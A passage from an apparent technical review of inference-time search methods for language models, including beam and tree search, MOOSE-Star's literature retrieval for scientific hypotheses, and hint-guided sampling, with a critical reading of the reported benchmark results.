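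This comparison doesn't show that the search caused the gains, because the vote didn't use the scorer. The vote also seems to have been a weak baseline. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it scored 78.4%, while a single attempt scored 82.4%. Beam search also scored 82.4%, which is four points better than the vote but no better than a single attempt.

Papers disagree similarly about Monte Carlo tree search. Kim and colleagues say that with a verifier it consistently beats best-of-n, and in their test it was slightly more accurate than beam search and generated fewer tokens. Cinquin and colleagues found that it generated four times as many tokens as beam search. The number of tokens depends heavily on settings such as how many solutions the search may try and whether it stops at the first good one, so neither token comparison holds for the method in general.

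### More search, worse answers

A larger budget can also reduce the accuracy of a search that never prunes. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested Monte Carlo tree search in the style of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a learned value instead of playing them out. They trained Llama2-7B and a scorer on GSM8K school mathematics problems and the Game of 24. As they increased the size of the search, accuracy first rose and then fell.

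In the trees behind wrong answers, the search had returned repeatedly to a few branches and hardly tried the rest. The method tends to choose the most-visited branch, so a branch favoured early could be chosen simply because the search had spent so much time on it. A larger budget made this imbalance worse.

Their replacement, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its budget among the possible next steps. It uses Sequential Halving, which eliminates the worse half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and 24 trials, the first round gives each candidate one trial, the second gives two to each of the remaining four, and the third gives four to each of the last two. ReSCALE still eliminates candidates permanently, but only after each has had as many trials as its rivals. It also adds random noise to the steps' probabilities, so that less likely steps sometimes become candidates.

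| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

ReSCALE needed no further training of the model or the scorer. In a separate test on GSM8K, it reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered that by 4.7 points and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7, so Sequential Halving's fairer division of the budget mattered more than the noise.

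ReSCALE improved steadily but needed many more tokens to do so, gaining 3.3 points on GSM8K as usage rose from at most 2,000 to at least 16,000 tokens per problem. At small budgets the older method was slightly better on both tasks, and its decline on the Game of 24 was about as large as the variation between settings. The model is also old. In tests by Li and colleagues, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B solved 72% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt.

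The Game of 24 results are still good evidence for search. Best-of-32 used about 2,500 tokens per puzzle and solved 54.1%, while both searches solved over 83% with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K, where best-of-32 solved 53.4% and a small AlphaZero-style search solved 56.0% with fewer tokens. A wrong first move in the Game of 24 usually ruins the attempt, as Yao and colleagues found with GPT-4, so catching it early saves many tokens. The scorer was also trained on Game of 24 puzzles. Both advantages were weaker in the 23 sets of mathematics problems, where many attempts were already right and most problems were of kinds absent from the scorer's training data.

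### Giving weaker beginnings a chance

If the scorer is only partly reliable, a search can use the scores to divide its budget without discarding any partial solution outright. REBASE, a method from *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives each partial solution a share of the continuations according to the softmax of its score. Suppose four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is 16 continuations. REBASE would give them about 5, 4, 4 and 3, while a beam search that kept the best two would give them 8, 8, 0 and 0.

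In the paper that introduced it, REBASE was more accurate than both sampling and Monte Carlo tree search in every test. The tests used mathematics problems and compared the methods at equal computation. With REBASE, the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma-7B was about as accurate as the 34-billion-parameter version with half the computation. The final answer was chosen by best-of-n or by a vote weighted by the scores. Monte Carlo tree search often left solutions unfinished and so had fewer votes to count, which may explain part of REBASE's advantage over it. According to *ETS* (2025), REBASE also produces more varied solutions than beam search and is more accurate for the same number of model calls.

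Yu and colleagues tried a related change in their beam search, randomly choosing which partial solutions to keep, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. This increased how often the search kept a usable partial solution by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and 3 to 6 on MATH. The gain was larger, 5 to 12 points, on difficulty levels missing from the training data. They measured only the selection steps, so it is unclear how many more problems a complete search would solve.

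Li and colleagues' entropy-gated branching instead uses the scorer for fewer choices. It follows the model's ordinary output until the probabilities for the next token are widely spread, a sign of uncertainty. It then goes back to the first such token and tries several continuations from there. The method was at least as accurate as beam search in 22 of the 30 cases and ran 31% to 75% faster on the mathematics problems.

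VGB, the backtracking method from Rohatgi and colleagues, deals with small scoring errors that build up over a long text. Their example is a model that writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* is forbidden. Suppose the scorer overrates every string that ends in *a* by 10%. A procedure that never backtracks then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The excess is hard to notice after 100 letters, with about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, but after 10,000 letters there are about 5,238 instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many. The procedure still writes only valid strings, but at this length it almost never produces a typical one.

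VGB makes the chance of stepping back proportional to the current text's score. The search is therefore more likely to enter an overrated beginning but also more likely to leave it, and the two effects cancel. If the scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor and an exact check is available for finished texts, VGB produces finished texts with the right frequencies, whatever their length.

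With this protection, the number of moves grows at least with the square of the text's length, so a text of 100 steps would need on the order of 10,000 moves instead of 100. In one experiment, a small model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and an AI judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from a forward-only search. Most of the improvements in the experiments required extra computation, and none of the tasks involved long mathematical reasoning.

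## Retrieving the missing ideas before composing a hypothesis

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search choose among steps the model writes, so they cannot help when the model almost never writes a useful one, as on the hardest questions in Snell and colleagues' study. If someone has already published the missing idea, a program can search the literature for it. MOOSE-Star, which Yang and Bing presented at ICML in 2026, does this to compose scientific hypotheses.

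The system treats a hypothesis as a background (a research question with a short survey of what was known) plus a few ideas from other papers. For example, backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, drew on the chain rule from calculus. TOMATO-Star, a dataset released with the system, divides each of 108,717 papers into a background, the earlier papers that supplied its main ideas (usually one to three) and the part of the hypothesis that came from each idea. The number of ideas is the depth, d.

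One of the test papers, from October 2025, has a depth of two. It is about how to keep microglia, the immune cells of the nervous system, alive after a spinal cord injury. One idea comes from a review of how lysosomes, the compartments where cells digest waste, can leak enzymes and kill the cell. The other comes from a 2011 paper on TFEB, a protein that switches on the genes for making new lysosomes.

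### Splitting the hypothesis into searches and additions

A model that writes the whole hypothesis from the background has to think of every idea and combine them all in one attempt. Yang and Bing split the probability of doing so into two factors for each idea. For two ideas:

P(h | b) ≈ P(i1 | b) × P(h1 | b, i1) × P(i2 | b, h1) × P(h2 | b, h1, i2)

Here b is the background, i1 and i2 are the ideas, h1 is the hypothesis after the first idea, and h2 is the finished hypothesis, h. The factors for i1 and i2 correspond to retrieval (finding the right paper), and those for h1 and h2 correspond to composition (working that paper's idea into the hypothesis).

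An exact formula would add up every set of papers, in every order, that could lead to the same hypothesis. They avoid this by assuming that each hypothesis has a single minimal set of ideas and that the ideas arrive in a fixed order. They also assume that each step depends only on the background and the hypothesis so far. (They give a version that allows any order, but it keeps the single set.)

The split makes it possible to train a model on each task separately. For retrieval, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 152,000 examples of picking the right paper out of 15 raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 54.4%, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model tested, scored 54.9%.

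The trained model's accuracy depends heavily on how similar the 14 wrong papers are to the right one. In the original mix, about a third were similar and the rest were random. Accuracy was 78.6% when all 14 were random and 53.4% when all were similar. *ResearchBench* (2025), which also has models choose from groups of 15 papers, found that they select wrong papers more often when those papers are closer to the topic.

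Composition improved less. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 12 according to how much of the published motivation, mechanism and method it recovered. Given the right paper, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.05 to 4.68 after training on composition alone, and to 5.02 after training on both tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.82 without special training, but its answers were more than twice as long, which helps on a score that rewards coverage.

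### A tree of papers

The model cannot read thousands of papers for every question, so MOOSE-Star arranges them in a tree. A program turns each paper into a vector with SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on scientific documents, and groups papers with similar vectors. It then groups the groups until it reaches a single root. Each group can have at most 15 members. If one is too large, the program moves the member furthest from its centre to the nearest group with room.

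Starting at the root, a best-first search always opens the unopened branch with the highest score. One retrieval call then gives a probability to each of its children. The score of a branch is the geometric mean of the probabilities on the path to it:

score = (p1 × p2 × … × pm)^(1/m)

A plain product of probabilities would favour short paths, because each further step makes the product smaller. Suppose the root has two promising branches with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search opens the first and finds a child with a probability of 0.5. The product for that child is 0.30, which is below the other branch's 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0.55, so the search continues downward. If the best child had a probability of only 0.2, the geometric mean would be 0.35 and the search would switch to the other branch.

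Unlike beam search, this method never discards a branch, so it eventually reaches every paper. Its weakness is that each probability is relative only to the paper's neighbours, so a mediocre paper in a group of irrelevant ones can score higher (0.9) than a good paper in a group of good ones (0.2).

*LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (Gupta, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes LATTICE, a similar tree search for documents in general. LATTICE adds some of the best candidates from other branches to each comparison, which gives the model a common reference. On biology questions, ranking quality rose from 46.9 out of 100 without reference documents to 69.5 with ten. The way the tree is built can also matter. On a set of mathematical theorems, LATTICE scored 46.0 when a language model chose the groups and 33.5 when the tree was made by clustering vectors,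 as MOOSE-Star's is. On biology the difference was only 1.8 points.

### Papers that are nearly right

A search may miss the right paper and return a similar one. Yang and Bing prepare the model for this by also training it on examples that replace the right paper with a similar one but keep the same target hypothesis. If any of M similar papers would do, the search only has to find that group. In the best case, retrieval then takes a number of calls proportional to log(N/M) for a collection of N papers, plus up to M compositions.

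The scores, again out of 12, show how far a substitute can replace the right paper:

| Paper supplied | Trained on right papers only | Also trained on substitutes | Also trained on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 4.68 | 4.73 | 5.02 |
| Close substitute | 3.10 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Less close | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| Least close | 2.39 | 2.56 | 2.78 |

Training on substitutes raised the score by at most 0.17 points, while replacing the right paper with even a close substitute lowered it by about 1.6. A close substitute is therefore a poor replacement, at least for a model of this size. The score somewhat understates the value of substitutes, since it gives no credit for a sensible hypothesis that differs from the published one.

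### Pass rates for whole hypotheses and single steps

To compare whole attempts with single steps, Yang and Bing had a 32-billion-parameter model write hypotheses and score them against the published ones. A whole attempt passed only if it scored at least 8 out of 12 on every idea in the paper. The pass rate was 9.46% for papers with one idea, 1.17% for two and 0.23% for three.

Composition improved at later steps rather than collapsing in this way. When the model received the right paper and had to add only that paper's contribution, 20.2% of its attempts passed for the first idea, 24.7% for the second and 29.7% for the third. The later steps did better mainly on the method part of the score, probably because the model could also see the earlier parts of the published hypothesis.

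A single retrieval has a 54% chance of success, so one retrieval followed by one composition succeeds about 11% of the time for the first idea (0.544 × 0.202). The table multiplies the rates for an unchecked chain, and adds up the expected retries for a chain with a perfect check after every call:

| Ideas | Whole attempts that pass | Unchecked chains that pass | Calls per success, whole attempts | Calls per success, unchecked chain | Calls per success, checked chain |
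|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.46% | 11.0% | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.17% | 1.5% | 85 | 271 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 0.24% | 435 | about 2,520 | 18 |

An unchecked chain is hardly more likely to succeed than a whole attempt, and it takes two calls for each idea, so it does worse for the same number of calls. Checking reduces the number of calls needed for three ideas from 435 to 18, not counting the checks.

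Another of their experiments suggests that the unchecked chain can do worse than whole attempts even before counting calls. It used 500 papers with three ideas each and Gemini 3 Flash as an independent judge. The three composition steps passed 33.7%, 37.9% and 44.2% of the time. Multiplying these rates together, and by a 54% retrieval rate for each of the three ideas, gives an estimated success rate of 0.9% for the unchecked chain, while 1.71% of whole attempts passed on all three ideas.

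Multiplying average rates probably understates the chain's chances, because successes tend to occur together. In that experiment, whole attempts passed on 15.4% of individual ideas. If the three results were independent, 0.37% of attempts would pass on all three, but the actual rate was about five times that. Some papers are easier than others, which would help a chain too.

The same unevenness means that retries take more attempts than the table suggests. One version of the paper gives a composition pass rate of 47% to 52%, about twice the rates above. The lower rates are based on almost exactly eight times as many attempts as that version has steps, so the higher rates are probably the share of steps that passed at least once in eight attempts. If all steps were equally hard, about 87% of them would pass at least once in eight attempts. Many steps must therefore be much harder than average,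 and retrying those could take a very long time.

Whole attempts also have lower pass rates in that version: 2.09% for one idea, 0.13% for two, and zero in 12,000 attempts for three. At those rates, an unchecked chain would need fewer calls than whole attempts, and a checked chain's advantage would be even larger.

Each step in these calculations has favourable conditions. The composition rates apply when the model has the right paper and correct earlier steps. The retrieval rate applies to a choice among 15 papers that always include the right one, whereas a real search has to find that group of 15 first.

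### What it costs to reach the right paper

Yang and Bing tested the tree on 3,035 papers, which were the sources of the ideas in 1,658 test papers. They count every retrieval call until the search reaches the right paper, then add one composition call for every paper proposed up to and including that one. If the right paper is the twelfth proposal, they add twelve composition calls.

The search needed 67.78 retrieval calls on average, and the right paper's average rank was 813.40. By the cost rule, that makes about 881 calls for each idea, and composition accounts for 92% of them. The table compares this with their other methods and with two calculated extremes:

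| Method | Retrieval calls | Average rank of the right paper | Total calls per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices at every level | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tree search with a detailed direction | 63.05 | 742.50 | 806 |
| Tree search with a simple direction | 63.80 | 767.64 | 831 |
| Tree search | 67.78 | 813.40 | 881 |
| Tournament | 218 | 987.76 | 1,206 |
| Random order | 0 | 1,518 | 1,518 |

Three levels are enough for a perfect descent because 15 × 15 × 15 is 3,375, slightly more than the number of papers. This logarithmic growth is the stated best case. The measured search is far slower, taking a little over half the time a random order would take to reach the right paper.

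The tournament compares all the papers in groups of 15 and sends the winners to the next round, which takes 203 + 14 + 1 = 218 calls. Tree search uses about a third as many retrieval calls, the reduction that the study emphasises. But retrieval calls are a small part of the total, so the total falls by only 27%.

The "direction" in the table is a short statement of what the missing idea should provide. The system adds it to the question before searching. A simple direction restates what the background calls for. The detailed direction came from the published paper's contribution, so a real user would not have it, and even this direction reduced the total by only 9%.

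An average rank of 813 hides two very different kinds of result. On 200 test cases from October 2025, later than all of the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, the search placed the right paper:

- within the first 25 in 20% of cases
- within the first 50 in 28%
- within the first 100 in 29%

If each choice in a three-level descent were right 54% of the time, the search would go straight to the right paper in about 16% of cases, which roughly matches these results. Only two more cases succeeded between ranks 50 and 100, about as many as we would expect from a random order. The search seems either to find the right region early or to order the remaining papers little better than chance, although two cases are too few to be sure.

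The spinal cord paper is one of the successes. The search ranked the two right papers 12th and 1st, and GPT-5.4 then wrote additions that scored 9 and 12 out of 12. Yang and Bing point out that neither TFEB nor leaking lysosomes appears in the background. But the research question includes the phrase "lysosomal integrity and autophagy flux", and the top-ranked paper is titled *TFEB links autophagy to lysosomal biogenesis*, so an ordinary keyword search might have found that paper too.

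### The comparison with 9,500 samples

The main test compared MOOSE-Star with independent sampling, which the paper calls brute force, on 109 papers containing 200 ideas. MOOSE-Star completed all 109 papers within about 6,000 calls. Brute force levelled off at about 38.5% of the papers after roughly 9,500 samples. Brute force succeeded on about 53% of papers with one idea, 37% of those with two and 8% of those with three.

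These percentages measure different things. The guided curve counts a paper as complete when the search has reached its known right papers and completed the compositions along the way. Brute force must produce a hypothesis at least as good as MOOSE-Star's final output, which the system composed from those right papers. MOOSE-Star therefore meets the brute-force standard automatically.

The guided search was also certain to reach 100% eventually, because every correct paper is in the collection and the search never discards one. Each idea needs at most 218 retrieval calls and 3,035 compositions. Even a program that went through the collection in random order would complete every paper under this rule, with at most 9,105 calls for three ideas, which is fewer than the number of samples given to brute force. The useful information in the guided curve is therefore how quickly it rises. On average,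 the tree search needs about 58% as many calls as random order.

Yang and Bing use MOOSE-Star's output as the reference for two reasons. They consider a direct comparison of two hypotheses the most robust way to decide which is better, and they argue that an output written from all the right papers is a good stand-in for the published hypothesis. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair four times, twice in each order, to limit the effects of chance and position. This is a reasonable way to compare the quality of two texts, but it can't measure how often MOOSE-Star itself produces a good hypothesis, because MOOSE-Star's output is always the reference.

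Other results suggest that this is often the harder part. The search placed the right paper among the first 50 in 56 of the 200 test cases. Given the right paper, the 7-billion-parameter model scored at least 8 out of 12 in only one of those 56 cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 32. A user of the smaller system could use hundreds of calls to reach the right paper and still get a weak hypothesis from it.

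Differences in training also favoured MOOSE-Star. Its models were trained on many thousands of examples of retrieval and composition, while the brute-force model had no comparable training in writing whole hypotheses. Yang and Bing argue that such training is impractical because too few whole attempts pass to provide examples. This is a serious obstacle for papers with three ideas, but for papers with one idea up to 9% of attempts pass, which is enough to collect examples and train the brute-force model for a fairer comparison.

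Brute force also had advantages. It was scored on coverage, so one success among about 9,500 samples was enough, and the judge could find it by comparing the samples with a reference based on the right papers. Having so many samples also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it accepted one in every 10,000 inadequate hypotheses, about 61% of papers would count as solved even if every sample were inadequate.

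The fall from 53% to 8% is better evidence for the argument about depth, because it compares brute force only with itself. Some of the fall may come from the reference, which contains more correct ideas for the deeper papers and so is harder to match. But the separate pass rates, which do not use this reference, also fall sharply with depth.

At a pass rate of 9.46%, whole attempts at papers with one idea need about 11 calls per success on average. Even at 2.09% they need only 48, far fewer than the 881 calls for a tree search. Yet in the comparison, 9,500 samples solved only about half of these papers. Yang and Bing warn that the pass rates and the comparison come from tests with different models and standards, so the numbers do not combine exactly. They attribute the contrast to the spread of difficulty, which also slows the growth of coverage on other benchmarks. Retrieval could be worth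 hundreds of calls on the hard papers but wasteful on the easy ones.

### Searching without knowing the answer

In real use, the program gets no signal when it reaches the right paper. By then it would have about 813 drafts of the first step, and it would have to identify the good one before searching for the second idea. If it could not, every draft would be a possible starting point for the next search. Two ideas would then give about 660,000 combinations of papers, and three would give more than 500 million. The rule for counting calls can add the calls for each idea, rather than multiply them, only because it uses the known answer as a perfect check on each step.

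With so many candidates, a check that accepted 5% of wrong drafts would accept about 40 before reaching the right paper. It might also reject the right paper's draft, since only about one composition in five passes at the first step. Allowing for this would take about five drafts of the right paper, and because the program can't identify that paper in advance, it would have to write five for every paper, or about 4,000 per idea instead of 813.

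The collection is also unusually small and favourable. All 3,035 of its papers supplied an idea to some test paper, so it contains none of the literature that inspired no test paper. The preprint server arXiv alone holds more than three million papers. A perfect descent through three million would need only six levels, but if the right paper stayed about 27% of the way down the list, the program would write around 800,000 drafts for each idea. Tests with one size of collection cannot show which estimate is closer.

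### Simpler ways to find the paper

An obvious alternative to the tree is to rank all the papers by how similar their vectors are to the question's vector, then compose hypotheses from the top of the list. This would need almost no retrieval calls, but MOOSE-Star does not test it. The tournament is a weak substitute because it uses the same model as the tree to choose papers and needs more than three times as many retrieval calls as the tree.

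Results from computer science suggest that this ranking could be a strong competitor. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects, or could have. They tested how well systems could find those papers among about 191,000, given only the original research question. The best embedding model placed 48% of the useful papers in its top 20. Agents that ran repeated searches with a language model found 42%, even though they could use an embedding model as a tool.

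The tasks are too different to compare 48% directly with MOOSE-Star's 20% within the first 25. But SPECTER2, the embedding model used to build MOOSE-Star's tree, was among the weakest that Kim and colleagues tested. It found 20% of the useful papers for broad questions and 23% for narrower ones, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose model, found 37% and 51%. Improving the tree by changing the embedding model might be easier than improving the search through it.

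The researchers' answers also cast doubt on the assumption that each hypothesis has a single set of ideas. The researchers named about three useful papers for each broad question and six for each narrower one, and the finished papers did not cite 44% of those named for the narrower questions. If three of MOOSE-Star's 3,035 papers could each supply the missing idea, a search in random order would reach one of them after about 759 papers on average. The tree search would also reach one sooner, so it could need fewer than 881 calls, and its advantage over simpler methods could be larger or smaller.

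A tree can still beat a similarity ranking when the connection between question and paper takes some reasoning to see. Gupta and colleagues compared LATTICE with a method that has a language model reorder the 300 papers an embedding model ranks highest. They tested both at a range of token budgets, with the same language model and scoring prompt. Reordering did better at small budgets because its initial list was already fairly good. At larger budgets it stopped improving because it could not recover documents missing from the list, and LATTICE finished about 5 points ahead on biology and robotics, 4 on earth science and less than 1 on economics. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the tree did not add enough on ordinary search tasks to justify the extra computation.

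A similar test of MOOSE-Star would run the same composition model on papers taken from the tree, from an embedding ranking and in random order, then compare the finished hypotheses with the published ones after equal numbers of calls. Adding random papers to the brute-force prompts would also help, because part of MOOSE-Star's benefit may come from the variety any new paper brings to a prompt, even a wrong one.

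## Steering whole attempts with hints

A model may have learned the theorem or technique a problem needs but rarely try it. A short hint in the prompt could then get the model to use it. In concept-guided sampling, one model proposes several ideas for a problem, and a program divides a fixed number of complete attempts among them. The prompt for each attempt contains the question and one idea. The method doesn't check individual steps, so it amounts to independent sampling from several prompts instead of one.

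### When hints raise coverage

Suppose there are n attempts and M ideas, and an attempt that uses idea j succeeds with probability pj. Each idea gets n/M attempts, so the coverage for the problem is:

coverage = 1 − [(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pM)]^(n/M)

Without hints, coverage after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the plain prompt's success rate. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) shows that hints raise coverage exactly when the average of −ln(1 − pj) over the ideas is greater than −ln(1 − p), where pj is the success rate with idea j. For small probabilities, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the ideas' average success rate must be higher than the plain prompt's.

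Take a problem with a 1% success rate without hints, which gives a coverage of 63.4% over 100 attempts. With two ideas and 50 attempts for each, the results could be:

| Success rate with one idea | Success rate with the other | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 63.6% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 53.0% |

An idea that doubles the success rate only just makes up for a useless one. Adding another useless idea to the top row would reduce coverage from 78.2% to 63.8%, which is hardly better than with no hints. Orly and colleagues derive nearly the same threshold for temperature. If two kinds of question each have their own best temperature, splitting the attempts between those temperatures beats using one compromise temperature only if each question's best temperature more than doubles its success rate.

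In the top row, giving all 100 attempts to the good idea would reach 95.2%, but this requires knowing which idea is good. Giving them all to one of the two ideas at random would average only 47.6%, so dividing the attempts is a reasonable precaution.

Hints can help even if they don't make the model better at carrying out an idea. Suppose 90% of its attempts use an approach that never works, and the other 10% use one that works 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 1%. Hints that split the attempts evenly between the two approaches raise it to 5%, and coverage over 100 attempts goes from 63.4% to 99.5%. But if the model already used the working approach 90% of the time, the same hints would lower its success rate from 9% to 5%.

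### The gains reported for GuidedSampling

*GuidedSampling*, which Handa, Parmar and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, tests a version of this method. In the first call, the model names one useful theorem or concept. In each later call, it is given the ideas so far and names a different one, until there are enough or it replies that it has no more. The program then divides about 100 attempts among the ideas.

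In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of (x − y)/(x^4 + y^4 + 6). Of 1,000 attempts without hints, 892 used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which Handa and colleagues report consistently led to a wrong answer. With hints, only 77 of 1,000 used it. The inequality does work here, but the model misapplied it. Applied correctly, it gives x^4 + 3 ≥ 4|x|, and the same for y, so the fraction can't exceed 1/4.

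The abstract reports an average improvement in pass@50 of about 21.6%, but the separate figures average 12.0%: 21.8% on MATH, 11.87% on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), 11.28% on HumanEval (programming) and 3.08% on OlympiadBench. In another of the paper's results, coverage is also 12 points higher with hints, at 60.2% against 48.2% without, using about 100 calls each, so 12 points is probably the better summary.

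Even that figure is somewhat inflated, because Handa and colleagues chose the number of ideas that scored best on each benchmark. Gemma-3-27b-it's coverage on GPQA rose from 70.20% to 92.42%, but GPQA is multiple-choice, so some of the gain could come from hints that merely spread the guesses over more of the options.

The method did worse than plain sampling when the ideas were poor. Qwen2.5-3B produced only 1.13 distinct ideas per HumanEval problem, and its coverage fell. With ideas from Llama-3.2-3B, which produced 7.58 per problem, the method beat plain sampling by 3.65 points.

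The benefit was much less consistent when a vote chose the answer. Average accuracy was 35.87% with hints and 32.80% without, but hints helped in only three of eight combinations of model and benchmark, made no difference in one and hurt in four. The whole average gain came from Llama-3.2-3B on HumanEval, where accuracy rose by 25 points.

### A stronger baseline

Labiad and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500 with five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tested all 25 pairings of one size as the source of ideas and one as the solver. They kept the original procedure and prompts for generating ideas but changed the solver's sampling settings to a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, both with and without hints. The original baseline had used 0.8 and 0.5.

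At these settings, hints lowered coverage in 24 of the 25 pairs and raised it by 0.1 points in the other, for an average loss of about one point. Plain sampling already reached 89.2% to 96.2% coverage, depending on the solver, so a gain of 21.8 points was impossible.

With a top-p of 0.5, whenever the model gives one token at least half the probability, every attempt has to use that token. A hint changes the prompt and so restores some of the variety that this setting removes. Labiad and colleagues don't report the 25 comparisons at the old settings, so we can't separate the effect of temperature from that of top-p in their results.

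Another possible explanation is that most pairs hardly tested the method. The Qwen models produced only 1.02 to 1.68 ideas per problem on average, so often nearly all attempts at a problem had the same hint. But Llama-3.2-3B produced 3.18 ideas per problem, and its coverage still fell from 88.1% to 86.7%. The baseline's settings therefore seem to matter more than the number of ideas.

Tuning the temperature is not always a substitute for changing the prompt. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that raising the temperature to 2.6 brought a model's coverage on programming problems to 91.0%, within 5 points of a version trained to give varied answers, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. But the programs were still much less varied in structure. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), varying how each attempt began gave higher coverage than temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, most clearly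 with 8 to 32 attempts.

### Ten ideas from one call

Labiad and colleagues then changed how the model generates ideas. A single prompt asks it to analyse the problem and list up to ten specific, distinct ideas without solving it. They kept the less restrictive sampling settings and tested this on MATH problems that the solver had failed 100 times in a row.

Coverage rose in 22 of the 25 pairs, and the average gain across all 25 was 4.5 points. The original procedure also raised coverage on these problems, by an average of 2.0 points. Choosing hard problems alone therefore turned its small loss into a small gain, and the longer lists of ideas roughly doubled that gain.

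Hard problems are worth looking at because, as Orly and colleagues show, extra attempts help most on problems with a success rate of about 1/n. Much easier problems get solved with or without help, and much harder ones hardly ever get solved. But the hard set can be a small part of a benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter solver had failed on only 178 of roughly 5,000 MATH problems, and ideas from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its coverage on those by 8.8 points, or about 16 problems.

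### Training the model that writes the hints

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, had already trained a small model to write hints. They first trained it on examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, and they also trained the solver. On a 2025 mathematics competition, their system reached 87% coverage at the largest budget, while a model trained without hints reached 82% with the same number of solutions. The hints also raised the single-attempt accuracy of o4-mini, which had not been trained to use them, from 80.38% to 85.83%.

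Labiad and colleagues trained only the hint writer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and left the 32-billion-parameter solver unchanged. They used 10,776 mathematics problems on which the solver succeeded less than 5% of the time. Each training step works like this:

1. The small model writes eight lists of ideas for a problem.
2. The solver makes 128 attempts with each list, divided as evenly as possible among its ideas.
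3. A judge compares every answer with the known correct one.
4. Each list receives a reward equal to the success rate of its best idea.
5. Reinforcement learning makes lists with above-average rewards more likely.

They also tried a simpler reward of 1 if any of the 128 attempts was right and 0 otherwise. This reward provides no training signal when all eight lists succeed or all eight fail. After 200 steps, its coverage was 35.3%, compared with 39.2% for the graded reward, but it caught up after about 300 steps.

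The main test used 1,000 other problems on which the solver had failed all 128 attempts. Omni-MATH 2 is a separate benchmark that they filtered in the same way but did not use for training:

| Source of the hints | One attempt | 128 attempts | 128 attempts, Omni-MATH 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.23% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% | 15.0% |
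| Untrained 32B model | 0.82% | 33.8% | 15.3% |
| Trained 7B model | 2.18% | 39.2% | 18.6% |

The generic hints were advice such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Another control paired each problem with the trained model's ideas for a different problem, and coverage was 23.9%. Almost any change to the prompt may therefore add 4 or 5 points here, but most of the 20-point gain depends on the ideas being relevant.

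Coverage also rose with the number of ideas. When all 128 attempts used one idea picked at random from the trained model's list, coverage was 22.7%. It rose to 28.1% with two ideas, 32.7% with four and 39.8% with ten, while the success rate of a single attempt stayed between 2.15% and 2.44%. A single relevant idea made each attempt about nine times as likely to succeed as a plain attempt, but it barely raised coverage because it helped a great deal on some problems and not at all on most. With more ideas, at least one was more likely to suit the problem.

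Some of the trained model's hints also contain part of the solution. One problem starts with x², integrates it from 0 to x repeatedly, and asks for the sum of all the resulting functions. The untrained model's hint was to look for a pattern and use induction. The trained model's hint gave the first two integrals, x³/3 and x⁴/12, and a proposed general form. This is close to decomposition, with the small model taking the first step and the solver continuing from it. An AI judge found the answer in only 0.44% of the hints.

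The same hints improved Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from a different family. Its coverage on the 1,000 problems was 26.2% without hints, 28.9% with its own ideas, 31.3% with ideas from the untrained 7B model and 34.3% with ideas from the trained one. Ideas from the untrained model were enough for more than half of the 8-point gain. On Omni-MATH 2 the gain was only 1.5 points, and the success rate of a single attempt fell slightly.

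### Choosing problems that the baseline had failed

The plain solver could still reach 19.0% on these problems because some were very hard rather than impossible. A problem with a 0.5% success rate per attempt has a 53% chance of producing 128 failures in a row, and then a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. Labiad and colleagues compared the hints with fresh attempts, so this effect does not inflate the gain. Comparing them with the original score of zero would have made the gain look nearly twice as large.

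The filter does favour hints in another way, because it keeps only problems on which the solver's usual approach had failed. Labiad and colleagues do not report how the trained hints affect ordinary problems, where a hint could lead the model away from a usual approach that often works. The result applies most directly to someone who has a reliable checker and has already made 128 unsuccessful attempts at a problem. Another 128 plain attempts would solve 19% of these problems, compared with 39% for 128 attempts with trained hints.

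Much of this gain depends on having a checker. Even on the problems with at least one success, only about 6% of the hinted attempts were correct on average, so the correct answer would rarely win a vote.

### The cost of training

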